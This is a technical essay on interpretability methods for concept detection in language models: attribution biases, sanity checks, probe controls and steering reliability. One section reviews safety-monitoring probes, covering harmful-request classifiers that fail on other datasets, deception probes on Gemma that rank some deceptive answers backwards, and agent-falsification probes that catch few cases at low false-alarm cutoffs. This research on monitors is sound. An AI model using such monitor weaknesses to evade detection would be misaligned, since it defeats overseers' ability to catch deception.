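Partition SHAP estimates Shapley values by grouping tokens. The plain gradient shows the strongest biases in every column and is the closest method to AxBench's formula for I×G. Bias also varies widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. For the plain gradient in ModernBERT, position bias reached 0.66 on sequences of full stops and commas, with the first token winning far too often. On the 20 punctuation marks, position bias was only 0.05, but word bias was 0.56.

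Some of these preferences may come from the classifiers rather than the attribution methods. A network trained on random labels can happen to learn to rely on the first token, and a faithful method would then highlight that token. But the six methods often gave different results for the same classifiers, so the classifiers can't account for all of the bias. Kamp and colleagues also found that the method least like the others was usually the most biased. For position bias, this held in all six combinations of model and dataset.

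Two common checks, *comprehensiveness* and *sufficiency*, failed to detect the problem. They measure how the classifier's probability changes after removing the top token or keeping only that token, respectively. Both were near zero for every method because a classifier that has learned nothing barely changes its output when tokens are removed. Good values on these checks are therefore reassuring only if the classifier works.

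The biases were smaller on a real task. Kamp and colleagues trained the same models to recognize sentences about causes. Each text had three sentences, either all causal or all non-causal, and was tested in all six possible orders. The classifiers had F1 scores above 0.98. An unbiased method's top token should fall in each of the three sentence positions equally often, and most methods came close. BERT's attributions leaned slightly towards the last sentence, especially in the non-causal texts. The top tokens in those texts also included more function words and punctuation, since there was no word like "because" to pick out.

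The same experiment would work on AxBench. Heads trained on shuffled labels would show which positions and tokens score highest when the labels are unrelated to the concept. If heads trained on the real labels also score them highest in negative passages, those scores are mostly bias.

### Randomisation tests

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests for attribution on images, one of which is shuffling the labels. If the scores hardly change when the classifier has learned something completely different, they can't be explaining what it learned.

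"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" uses a *data randomisation test*, which compares the attribution scores of a normally trained network with those of a network trained on shuffled labels until it has memorized more than 95% of them. Its *model randomisation test* replaces a trained network's weights with random values, starting with the layer nearest the output and working down. The paper applies both tests to handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, and the second also to a large photograph classifier.

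Randomizing the model's weights changed plain gradients a great deal, as it should. Guided backpropagation, an older method that violates sensitivity, hardly changed even when all the weights were random. Its images still outlined the objects neatly, but an edge detector did the same without using a classifier.

Adebayo and colleagues got different results for I×G and IG depending on whether they kept the signs of the scores. With absolute scores, the ranking of pixels stayed similar after they had randomised several layers. With signed scores, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers. The results differ because both methods multiply by the input, so a pixel with a value of zero scores zero whatever the gradient is. The magnitudes therefore partly reflect the picture, while the signs depend on what the network has learned.

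This supports the hypothesis about absolute values, but more for AxBench's IG than for its I×G. The IG formula multiplies by $h_t-h'_t$ and then drops the signs, the combination that did badly here. The I×G formula doesn't multiply by the input, and plain gradients passed the test.

For a concept detector, the most useful version of the test randomises only the head. It takes no training and leaves Gemma's hidden representations unchanged. A random head with small weights has learned nothing about concepts or writers, and it gives probabilities near 0.5, so its sigmoid isn't saturated. If I×G still has an AUROC near 0.25 with such heads, the cause must lie in the passages or in Gemma, such as the passages' length or the size of Gemma's vectors. If the AUROC moves to about 0.5, the trained heads are responsible, and the most likely causes are saturation and evidence against the concept. Heads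 trained on shuffled labels would help separate those two causes, because their probabilities can be just as extreme as those of the real heads.

Sarpong and Commey describe the two tests as necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass both and still be useless for a particular task. In AxBench, for example, a score built from plain gradients ranked passages backwards, even though plain gradients had passed the tests on images. Later work also questions whether failing the tests is always a bad sign. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* mostly used pictures with a single object, where almost any classifier has to use the same pixels. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) built pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these pictures, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed.

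The result can also depend on the measure used to compare two sets of scores. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) tested SplitLRP by randomising the last three layers of an image classifier. The scores before and after had a rank correlation of about 1.00, but a structural similarity of only about 0.45 to 0.56. This is less of a problem for concept detection, because AUROC can serve as the measure.

### What the impossibility theorems cover

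Attribution can fail even when its settings are well chosen. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that complete and linear methods, including IG and SHAP, can be no better than guessing at certain questions about how a small change in one feature affects a model's output, such as whether increasing the feature would raise or lower the output.

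One variable is enough to see why. Take a baseline input of 0, a real input of 1 and two models:

$$f_A(x)=x,\qquad f_B(x)=\begin{cases}2x & x\le 0.75\\ 3-2x & x>0.75.\end{cases}$$

Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the real input, so by completeness IG gives $x$ a score of 1 in both. But raising $x$ slightly above 1 raises the output of $f_A$ and lowers that of $f_B$. The IG score alone cannot distinguish the two models. The plain gradient can, since it is 1 for $f_A$ and −2 for $f_B$.

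The general theorem applies to any rule that uses a feature's attribution score to decide between two possible behaviours near the input. The rule's success rates for the two behaviours, each measured on the model where it is lowest, can't add up to more than 1, which a coin toss also achieves with 0.5 for each.

The proof assumes that the baseline input lies outside the neighbourhood of interest, which is nearly always true. It also assumes that the set of possible models is flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the input with a simple two-piece linear shape elsewhere, which holds for large ReLU networks. One can then change the function far from the input until the score takes any chosen value, without changing the function near the input.

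The worst case may not occur in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. They used attribution scores to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. IG and SHAP performed close to chance in almost every case. IG usually did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline than with zero, but often not by much. Plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular datasets, and no method did well on images.

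These results don't explain AxBench's scores. Detecting a concept means deciding whether it is present in the text, whereas the theorem is about inferring how a model would respond to a change. The theorem also covers only complete methods, and AxBench's IG isn't complete because it takes absolute values. Finally, "no better than guessing" describes the worst possible model, so it gives no reason to expect an average AUROC below 0.5 over 500 trained heads. The theorem does rule out a common way of interpreting the scores of individual tokens. A high IG score for "Bridge" doesn't guarantee that a slightly stronger mention would raise the head's output.

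#### Replies to the theorems

Taimeskhanov and Garreau respond by giving up completeness. They argue that the usual axioms are too restrictive, so they keep only linearity and build attributions for complicated functions from attributions for very simple ones. One version scores a feature by the model's average output when that feature is fixed and the others vary. Their work shows that useful alternatives to completeness exist, but this score still depends on how the model behaves far from the input.

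*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scoring features one at a time can fail even for a simple function with a single group of correlated features, and that scoring the group as a whole can succeed. It therefore objects that the theorem makes complexity look like the problem. Group scoring suits text well because words can mean something together that none of them means alone. A single score for "Golden Gate Bridge" avoids having to divide the credit among the three words.

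*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) gives the most general treatment. It defines an explanation as informative if it narrows down how the model could behave on other inputs more than the prediction alone does. If we know only that the model is differentiable, even the exact gradient at one input isn't informative, because the function can change arbitrarily a short distance away. The gradient becomes informative if we also know that the model's gradients and curvature are small everywhere. This is compatible with the result of Bilodeau and colleagues that the gradient can answer questions about sufficiently small changes, because Günther and colleagues ask about other inputs. Their proofs are for tabular data, but we can probably also learn more from a gradient in a language model when the function between the chosen layer and the output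 is simpler. For a concept head, that favours layers close to the head.

When two correlated features carry nearly the same information, equally good models can rank them in opposite orders. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a Lean-checked proof that no ranking can then be both faithful to each model and stable across all of them. Two heads with the same accuracy may therefore highlight different words, even if neither is wrong. Training several heads and comparing their rankings shows how much of a ranking to trust.

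Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model directly. This can be slow. In one of their examples, finding out whether any of ten pixels affects the output takes roughly 20,000 evaluations. Questions about words are often much easier. To find out whether the head depends on the word "Bridge", we can delete the word and run the passage again. This test doesn't rely on any theorem about attribution, but deleting words can produce odd text.

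### A checklist

The checks are in a practical order, starting with those that need no new gradients. The first matters most, because no attribution method can recover a concept that the head never learned.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The head itself ranks new passages badly | The head didn't learn the concept | Compute the AUROC of the head's output before using any gradients |
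| The head does well overall but badly on hard negatives | The head recognizes the writer | Train it on positives and negatives from the same writer |
| Scores are highest where the head's probability is near 0.5 | Saturated sigmoid | Divide by $p(1-p)$, or differentiate the raw score |
| The AUROC is about 0.5 with the raw score | Gradient size is nearly the same for every passage | Use the dot product with the token's vector |
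| Formatting or function words win in negative passages | Absolute values, or a bias towards certain words | Keep the signs, and compare with heads trained on shuffled labels |
| Scores rise or fall with passage length | Pooling | Compare maximum and mean on passages of equal length |
| The same position wins in most passages | Position bias, or the head's direct link to the last token | Leave out the first and last few tokens |
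| I×G and IG disagree strongly | The gradient changes along the path | Look for saturation in the head and in attention |
| IG changes greatly with the baseline input | The baseline isn't neutral at that layer | Check the head's output on it, and run neutral tokens through the earlier layers |
| Signed IG scores don't add up to the change in output | Too few steps | Increase the steps until the completeness gap is small |
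| The AUROC is the same with a random head | The scores reflect the passages, not the concept | Match positives and negatives for length and style |
| Equally accurate heads highlight different words | Correlated features | Average over several heads, or score whole phrases |

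## How far probes and steering can be trusted

The gradient methods scored below chance, so their failure was easy to see. Probes and steering vectors can fail while still scoring well, which makes their failures easier to miss. A probe is a trained classifier, so some of its accuracy may come from its own training rather than from anything the language model has computed.

### Control tasks

Suppose a probe recovers a property from hidden representations with 97% accuracy. The language model may have computed that property, or the probe may have worked it out from something simpler, such as which word is at each position. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, propose a way to tell how much the probe can do by itself. Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, which gives each word in a sentence one of 45 tags, such as noun or verb. In the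 matching *control task*, each distinct word receives a random tag and keeps it everywhere, so "bridge" might always be an adverb. Grammar is no help here. A probe can do well only by memorizing which tag goes with which word. *Selectivity* is the difference between the two accuracies:

$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on real tags}-\text{accuracy on random tags}.$$

Hewitt and Liang ran both tasks on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018.

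| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger nonlinear probe gains 0.1 points on the real tags, but it also learns almost all of the random ones, so the gain is poor evidence that ELMo encodes grammar in a nonlinear way. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units makes the probe more selective and barely reduces its accuracy. The usual remedy is dropout, which switches off random entries during training, but it did not reliably help. Linear probes are the most selective, though they still get 71.2% of the random tags right, which takes a lot of memorizing.

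Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe is slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but it is less selective on the first (26.0 against 31.4). Word identity is probably easier to recover from the first layer, which is closer to the input. The probe reached an accuracy of 96.3 even on an untrained network that only mixes ELMo's word embeddings at random.

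One objection is that high accuracy on the control task can come from the representations as well as from the probe, because random tags depend only on word identity, which hidden representations encode. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) encountered this problem with a method that obtains labels by prompting the language model instead of training a separate classifier. The method scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on real tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison. Other experiments in the paper suggested the opposite. It therefore seems safer to treat selectivity as a measure of how far word identity alone could explain the result.

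#### A control for passages

Control tasks suit properties of words, but *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a survey of objections to probing and their remedies, notes that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. The obvious version for passages is to shuffle their labels. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes control tasks roughly this way, as random labels on the inputs.

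Random labels are too easy a control for a probe tested on new passages. A random label on one passage carries no information about the label of another, so the control probe can only guess. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), control probes trained on shuffled labels stayed between 49.8% and 50.2% accuracy on a task with two equally common answers, while the real probes reached almost 100%. Such a result rules out some mistakes, such as test passages leaking into the training set, but the real probes could still rely on a shortcut, because shuffling breaks the labels' link to the shortcut as well as to the concept.

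A better control preserves the link between the suspected shortcut and the labels but breaks any other link between the hidden states and the labels. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this kind of control to test probes that predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will succeed. Transplants from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well by recognizing position alone. The control therefore shuffles labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers studied scored higher than the control, with an average AUROC gain of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

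For a concept detector, the equivalent control is to shuffle labels among passages by the same writer. This can't work on AxBench's training set because each writer's passages all have the same label. Shuffling would leave every label unchanged, so the control probe would be identical to the real one. The test requires passages with both labels from each writer.

### Information that the model may not use

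A control task tests whether the information comes from the representation, but not whether later layers use it. Blocks only add to the running vector, so information can stay there long after it was last used, or without ever being used.

Belinkov describes two experiments on whether models use the properties that probes recover. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data in which a property had the same value in every example, which made it useless for the task. Probes could still recover the property from the models' representations. Elazar and colleagues trained a linear probe for a property, removed its direction from the representations, and repeated this to remove what further probes could find. They then measured how well the model still predicted words. Removing a property that probes had recovered easily did not necessarily make the predictions much worse.

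However, Lovering and colleagues, whom Belinkov also cites, found that models tended to make predictions consistent with a property when a probe could extract it easily. Ease of extraction may therefore be a reasonable hint that the model uses the property, though it isn't proof. Whether Gemma uses the information matters if someone takes a probe as an account of how the model reaches its answers, but not if the probe is only meant to flag passages about the bridge.

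To test for use, one can remove the information and see what changes. The removal itself needs checking, as the subtitle of *Refit the Probe* warns: "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test". The eight travel-writing passages from earlier show why. There the hidden representation was $h=c\,(1,0)+t\,(1,1)$, with $c$ for the bridge and $t$ for travel writing, and the best probe direction was $(1,-1)$. If we remove that direction, what remains is the part along $(1,1)$:

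$$h\cdot(1,1)=c+2t .$$

What is left still contains $c$. The bridge passages score −5, −1, 3 and 7, and the others score −7, −3, 1 and 5, so the AUROC is 0.625. A model could keep using this remaining signal, and an experimenter who saw no change in its output would wrongly conclude that it never used the concept. Removing the DiffMean direction, $(1,0)$, leaves only $t$ and lowers the AUROC to 0.5.

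This advantage of DiffMean is general, because removing its direction gives both groups the same mean, and no linear probe can then reach a lower cross-entropy on those passages than a constant guess. Some information about the concept may still be detectable on new passages or by nonlinear probes, so the test includes training a fresh probe on what remains after the removal. That probe must fail before an unchanged output can suggest that the model was not using the concept.

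### Probes on changed data

The most serious practical problem with probes arises when they are used on passages that differ from their training passages. AxBench barely tests this because its training and test passages come from nearly the same process. Most of the evidence comes from safety monitoring, where a probe should flag kinds of harmful requests or deceptive answers that its builders did not anticipate.

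#### Harmful requests

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei et al., 2025) trained classifiers on the last token's representation at the last layer of seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. Each classifier learned to separate one set of harmful requests from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. The classifiers were at least 98.8% accurate on held-out requests from the same two sets, but they caught between 0% and 43% of the requests in HarmBench and AdvBench, two other collections of harmful requests.

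A badly placed cut-off could explain part of this result, but not all of it. With such a cut-off, a classifier may rank requests correctly and still call nearly all of them harmless. But six of the seven classifiers trained on ForbiddenQuestions, one of the two harmful sets, flagged a larger share of the harmless instructions in Dolly than of the harmful ones in HarmBench. On Llama-3.1-70B, the classifier flagged 5.4% of Dolly and 0.5% of HarmBench. One plausible reason is that these classifiers partly learned to separate questions from commands.

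Wang and colleagues looked for such shortcuts in three ways:

- They trained a naive Bayes classifier, which uses only counts of words and short phrases, on the same data. Most of its accuracies were above 95%.
- They had GPT-4o replace the harmful words and keep the sentence structure, so that a request to make a bomb became one to make bread. The probes still flagged 63–92% of these harmless texts.
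- They tried harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process. The false-alarm rate was 40–80%.

After GPT-4o paraphrased the bread-style requests, the probes correctly classified 83–100% of them as harmless. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the probes had relied on the way harmful requests are phrased. That is likely, but some of the bread-style requests were also strange, because the researchers had told GPT-4o to choose replacements that sounded like the original words. Their example turns "launder money" into "lauder clothes". Paraphrasing would have removed the strangeness along with the phrasing, so the experiment can't rule out that the strangeness had misled the probes.

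The paper also concludes that learning superficial patterns is inherent to probing, which is a stronger claim than its data support. Each classifier was trained on only one harmful set and one harmless set, so it could separate them by any difference between the two, not just harmfulness. The language models being probed classified 96.5–100% of the requests correctly when asked directly, so they clearly have the relevant information.

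*Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) tested probes trained on a wider mixture of 13 benchmarks, leaving out one at a time and testing each probe on the one left out. On Llama-3.1-8B, one such probe had an AUROC of about 0.81 on HarmBench. An AUROC is not directly comparable with an accuracy, and the two studies used different layers, but 0.81 is well above the 0.5 expected by chance.

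David and Fomin then added a short instruction after the user's message, asking the model to classify the input, and took the probe's input from the end of that instruction. This raised the HarmBench figure to about 0.91. The average gain over nine datasets was 3.8 points on Llama, 3.2 on Gemma and 0.6 on Qwen, whose scores were already near the maximum. Asking for the meaningless classes "A" and "B" did about as well as asking for "malicious" and "benign". Other wordings can lower scores. An instruction to read the message carefully reduced the score on one dataset from 83 to 63 points. David and Fomin work at Zenity, a security company, so they have a commercial interest in such monitors. However, their test leaves out whole datasets, which makes it stricter than those in most probe studies.

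The same test works for any concept whose passages come from several sources. Researchers can train the probe on all but one source, test it on the one left out, repeat this for each source, and report the lowest score as well as the average. If all the passages come from one source, this test is impossible, and the AUROC describes only how the probe performs on that source.

#### Deception

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, studied deception probes on layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, one of AxBench's four sites. To train a probe, they paired each factual statement with two system prompts, one asking the model to pretend to be honest and the other to pretend to be deceptive. They left out the last five tokens of each statement so the probe could not learn whether the statement was true. They tested the probe on ten datasets of the model's own honest and deceptive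 answers.

The generic probe's AUROC averaged 0.689 and ranged from 0.374 to 0.984. The lowest score came from a dataset in which the model is pressured to contradict facts it has learned. That score is below the 0.5 expected by chance, which shows that a probe can also rank passages backwards, and it is lower than the average for integrated gradients in AxBench. Probes trained directly on each dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the information was available in the representations.

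The generic probe also flagged fiction as deceptive. In one scenario, the model played a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation, and an airline executive asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before two crashes. The model answered truthfully, but the probe flagged the answer. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may respond to answers that are out of character for the role. A probe trained with a prompt about overt lies classified the answer correctly.

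They recommend a separate probe for each kind of deception, and their comparison of 2,000 probes gives some support. The choice of system prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the set of facts. The gains from specialized probes are less certain. Choosing the best one for each dataset raised the average score to 0.797, but they made that choice on the test data, which inflates the result. A single probe chosen on separate data reached only 0.721. On synthetic data with a known type of deception, the matching probe beat the generic one in 12 of 16 cases but ranked among the top three in only 8. The main lesson for a concept like the Golden Gate Bridge is that the contrast between positive and negative examples determines what the probe detects, so a loosely defined contrast makes the probe less specific.

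#### False alarms

Even a probe that transfers well can miss many cases when its cut-off is set to keep false alarms low. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes for deceptive behaviour by AI agents. It replayed transcripts of Gemini agents through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that model's representations. The probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the transcripts with falsification when the cut-off flagged 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when the cut-off flagged 1%.

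Those rates use different units, and this makes them look better than they are. The false alarms are per turn, while the detections are per transcript. If a transcript has 20 turns and false alarms are independent, a rate of 2% per turn means that

$$1-0.98^{20}\approx33\%$$

of honest transcripts contain at least one. At 1% per turn the figure is 18%, almost the same as the share of deceptive transcripts caught. Real false alarms probably cluster in certain transcripts, which would lower both figures.

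AUROC doesn't show how well a probe would work in practice, because it averages over all cut-offs, including many that nobody would use. A more practical test is to set the cut-off on ordinary text from the intended source, then measure how many true cases the probe catches at that cut-off. The test should also count false alarms in the unit that a person would have to review, such as a whole conversation.

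### Steering that works on average

Steering results are usually averages over many prompts. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked at the individual prompts behind them. They used Llama-2-7B-chat and 36 sets of two-choice questions, each about one behaviour, such as a willingness to have its goals changed. For every behaviour they computed a difference in means from 250 training examples, added it at layer 13, and measured its effect on 500 test questions. The measure was the change in the model's preference for the answer that shows the behaviour:

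$$\Delta=\big(\text{logit}(y^+)-\text{logit}(y^-)\big)_{\text{steered}}-\big(\text{logit}(y^+)-\text{logit}(y^-)\big)_{\text{unsteered}},$$

where a logit is the model's raw score for an answer.

The average effect was positive, but steering made the desired answer less likely ($\Delta < 0$) for about a third of all questions. The share ranged from 3% for the most reliable behaviour to 50% for the least reliable, where steering was as likely to lower the probability of the desired answer as to raise it. These shares count tiny decreases the same as large ones, so they may overstate the harm.

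Changing the training prompts didn't help much. Braun and colleagues tried seven formats, with and without instructions and worked examples, and none was clearly best. Cosine similarities between pairs of the resulting vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. So some vectors were almost perpendicular to each other but steered the same behaviour about equally well.

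What did predict reliability was how consistently the training examples pointed the same way. For each example, one can subtract the representation of the negative answer from that of the positive one and compare the result with the steering vector. Behaviours with high average similarity were easier to steer. So were behaviours whose positive and negative representations lay far apart along the steering direction, relative to their spread:

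$$d'=\frac{|\mu_+-\mu_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac12(\sigma_+^2+\sigma_-^2)}} ,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of each group along that direction. If both groups are bell-shaped with equal spread, a $d'$ of 1 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.76 and a $d'$ of 3 to 0.98. So for a single method, the concepts it detects well also tend to be the ones it steers well. AxBench's weak correlation between detection and steering compared different methods, so the two findings are compatible.

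Neither check requires generating text, so both are worth running before any steering. They should use passages that were not used to compute the vector. With 250 random vectors in each group and 4,096 independent entries per vector, the same number as in Llama-2-7B's representations, DiffMean would separate its own training data with a $d'$ of about 5.7 even if the labels were meaningless. The effect is smaller in real representations because they vary in fewer directions, but it can still make a useless vector look good.

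After steering, it helps to plot the change for every prompt and report the share that moved the wrong way. Braun and colleagues found that one third did, but they tested one model from 2023 on multiple-choice questions at a fixed steering strength, so this is not a general failure rate.

### Damage to the rest of the answer

Stronger steering tends to make a model's output less fluent and relevant, as AxBench's ratings showed. Jørgensen and Hansen, who defend SAE steering, still call it "*controlled* damage" to the model and consider it less useful in production for that reason.

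Ratings of fluency and relevance can miss other harm from steering, such as factual errors. Braun and colleagues cite a study by Stickland and colleagues that found that steering modestly reduced performance on other tasks. Such a loss may be acceptable in a demonstration that steers a model to talk about the Golden Gate Bridge but not in a medical assistant, so the average from someone else's benchmark is of limited use.

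A user can measure how much steering lowers the model's accuracy on unrelated tasks with a few hundred questions that have known answers and no connection to the concept. The model should answer them unsteered, steered with the concept's vector, and steered with several random vectors of the same length. If the random vectors lower accuracy just as much as the concept's vector, the steering is too strong, and reducing its strength may help. If only the concept's vector lowers accuracy, its direction probably includes something besides the concept, as the probe's direction did in the travel-writing example. The same random vectors can also serve as a control for the steering effect itself.

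### What a successful intervention establishes

If adding a vector makes the model write about the bridge, the vector can cause that behaviour. It doesn't follow that the model uses the same direction when it writes about the bridge without steering. Suppose the model's tendency to mention the bridge is

$$F=3x+\text{ReLU}(y-5),$$

where $x$ is 2 after a question about San Francisco and 0 otherwise, and $y$ never exceeds 1 in ordinary text. Adding 20 to $y$ raises $F$ by at least 15, so steering along $y$ works very well. But in ordinary text the second term is always zero, and every unsteered mention of the bridge comes from $x$.

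The almost perpendicular vectors that steered the same behaviour are a practical example of this problem. Although each can cause the behaviour, they can't all be the single direction that the model uses for it.

Jørgensen and Hansen argue that successful steering can confirm the "ground truth" label of an SAE feature, since steering is a causal experiment and doesn't depend on the quirks of a dataset. That is a fair point in favour of steering over studying activating texts alone. But steering confirms the feature's effect when someone increases its activation, which can differ from what the feature does in normal operation.

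One test is to record $h\cdot w$ on ordinary passages with the concept and check whether steering still works when it keeps $h\cdot w$ within that range. In the example, it would not, because $y$ has no effect below 5. A second test is to set the direction to its average value on passages where the model does write about the concept. Setting $y$ to its average changes nothing, while setting $x$ to 0 lowers $F$ from 6 to 0. Here too, researchers should confirm with a fresh probe that the removal worked before interpreting a lack of change.

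### Input features and output features

A feature can also respond to a concept without making the model produce it, which explains why some good detectors steer badly. Arad and colleagues distinguish *input features*, which respond to a pattern in the text so far, from *output features*, which make particular words more likely to come next. The two often differ because the model uses its representation at each token to predict the next one. At the word "primary", for instance, it is useful for the model to encode that the current word is "primary", but the next word is more likely to be "school".

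To measure both roles, Arad and colleagues first find the 20 tokens most associated with a feature. They pass the feature's direction straight to the model's final step, which turns a representation into scores for the next token, and take the 20 highest. This shortcut is called the *logit lens*. The *input score* is then the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are among those 20. For the *output score*, which they used as the filter on AxBench, they turn the feature up on a neutral phrase and take the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens. If that token has rank $r$ and probability $p$ in a vocabulary of size $V$, then

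$$P=\Big(1-\frac rV\Big)p,\qquad \text{output score}=P_{\text{steered}}-P_{\text{unsteered}} .$$

Gemma's vocabulary is so large that when a token is near the top of the ranking, the output score is almost exactly the rise in that token's probability.

Two features of Gemma-2 illustrate the difference:

| | "primary" feature, layer 8 | "hair" feature, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Input score | 0.822 | 0 |
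| Output score | 0.000005 | 0.808 |
| Moderate steering of "She saw a" | a teacher, with no mention of "primary" | a girl whose hair was a mess |
| Strong steering | "school" over and over | "hair" over and over |

The first feature is a good detector of the word "primary". Increasing its activation makes the model continue as if that word had just appeared.

Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from each layer of two Gemma-2 models. Features in the first half of the network tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while those in the last third showed the reverse. Features in between scored low on both. Few features scored high on both, and those that did often produced a neighbouring word instead of the intended one. For example, a feature associated with "contact" filled the text with "lenses".

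Keeping only features with output scores above 0.9 roughly doubled the number of associated tokens in the steered texts. Keeping the same number of randomly chosen features brought no improvement. Some of the gain would be expected anyway, because the output score and the measure of success both count the same 20 tokens. The AxBench results discussed earlier are better evidence, because a separate model judged the text.

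The input score can also miss features that detect a concept well. A feature that responds to "Golden Gate" and makes "Bridge" more likely could be an excellent detector and still have an input score of 0, because the tokens that activate it are not the ones it promotes. Broad concepts, such as statements about the condition of entities, may have no characteristic tokens.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that, across several steering methods and tasks, choosing the features whose activity correlated most strongly with a behaviour was not the best way to steer it.

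The output test takes one forward pass, needs no labelled passages, and also works for directions that don't come from an SAE. The researcher adds the DiffMean or probe direction while the model reads a neutral phrase, then lists the tokens whose probability rises most. If "Bridge", "Francisco" and "fog" appear, the direction is worth trying for steering. If the list has no clear theme, or contains only words that typically follow the concept in the training passages, the direction may still be a good detector.

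## Combining gradients with probes and steering

A probe gives a score without showing which words or features produced it. A steering vector changes what a model writes, but it may point in a direction that later layers hardly use. Gradients can help with both problems. Differentiating a probe's score on one passage explains that score. Averaging gradients over many examples gives a fixed direction that can steer the model on new text.

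### Attribution from a probe's output

The gradient of a linear probe's score $w\cdot h$ with respect to the hidden representation $h$ is just $w$. To learn more, we have to split $h$ into meaningful parts or follow the gradient back to the input words.

A sparse autoencoder provides such parts. If it rebuilds $h$ from feature activities $f_i$ and directions $d_i$, with a constant $b$ and an error $e$, then

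$$w\cdot h=\sum_i f_i\,(w\cdot d_i)+w\cdot b+w\cdot e .$$

The gradient of the score with respect to $f_i$ is $w\cdot d_i$, so gradient times activity is $f_i(w\cdot d_i)$. This is exactly what the feature adds to the score, and computing it takes no backward pass. Suppose a probe for the Golden Gate Bridge gives a passage a high score, and three features are active:

| Feature | Activity | $w\cdot d_i$ | Contribution |
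|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| San Francisco | 6 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Travel writing | 3 | −0.1 | −0.3 |

The largest contribution comes from "San Francisco", so the probe may be flagging passages about the city. Its AUROC would not show this if every test passage about San Francisco also mentioned the bridge.

If the features belong to an earlier layer than the probe, the product is only an estimate, because the computation in between is nonlinear. Mueller, Lee and colleagues used this kind of estimate to choose features for steering in *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025). They generated sentences with known values for four concepts: voice, tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For each concept value, such as positive sentiment, they looked for the best feature in several SAEs for Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

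In their main method, they pick the feature whose activity correlates most with the label. In the alternative, they train a probe on the model's last layer, differentiate its raw score with respect to each feature, multiply this gradient by the feature's activity, and pick the feature with the highest average product. To steer, they set the chosen feature to five times its maximum activity. At similar steering strengths, features chosen by gradient generally changed the target concept much more than those chosen by correlation.

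Features chosen by gradient were also slightly less selective, because the method favours a large effect on the target and doesn't penalise side effects. Mueller and colleagues measure *selectivity* as the size of the effect on the target divided by the total size of the effects on unrelated concepts. Even features chosen by correlation had low average selectivity, from 0.25 to 0.67 on Gemma-2-2B. At 0.25, the unrelated effects add up to four times the intended one. Each target has seven to nine unrelated values, so a typical side effect is about half as large as the intended effect.

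The comparison somewhat favours gradients, because success was also measured by the score of a probe on the last layer. A feature could change that score without changing the text much. Still, the result fits the finding by Arad and colleagues that features which detect a concept often do little to produce it.

### Concept-Targeted Attribution

Attribution graphs usually explain why a model favours a particular next word. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) introduces Concept-Targeted Attribution, which builds the same kind of graph for a probe's score. Suppose a neutral sentence quotes an insult from a harassment report, and the model continues with "removed". A graph for a toxicity probe can show how the model recognised the insult, which a graph explaining the choice of "removed" may leave out.

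The graph's nodes are features from *transcoders*, which resemble SAEs but learn to reproduce the output of a feed-forward block instead of a hidden representation. Palit and colleagues use a cross-layer version, in which a feature from one layer can also contribute to the outputs of later blocks. To trace influence, they hold the attention weights and normalization factors constant at their values for the prompt. This makes every path from a feature to the probe linear, so its contribution is easy to calculate. However, the method leaves out a feature's effect on the attention weights, as does RelP.

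They trained difference-in-means probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness. For each concept, they used the layer where the average score of positive passages rises most steeply. They then made two graphs for each prompt, one for the probe's score and one for the most likely next word, and removed different groups of features. The table gives the probe's score on Gemma-2-2B after each removal and, in brackets, the share of prompts on which the next word changed.

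| Concept and layer | Nothing removed | Features only in the probe's graph | Features only in the word's graph | Features in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, 22 | 102.5 | 41.3 (0%) | 101.8 (100%) | 36.5 (38%) |
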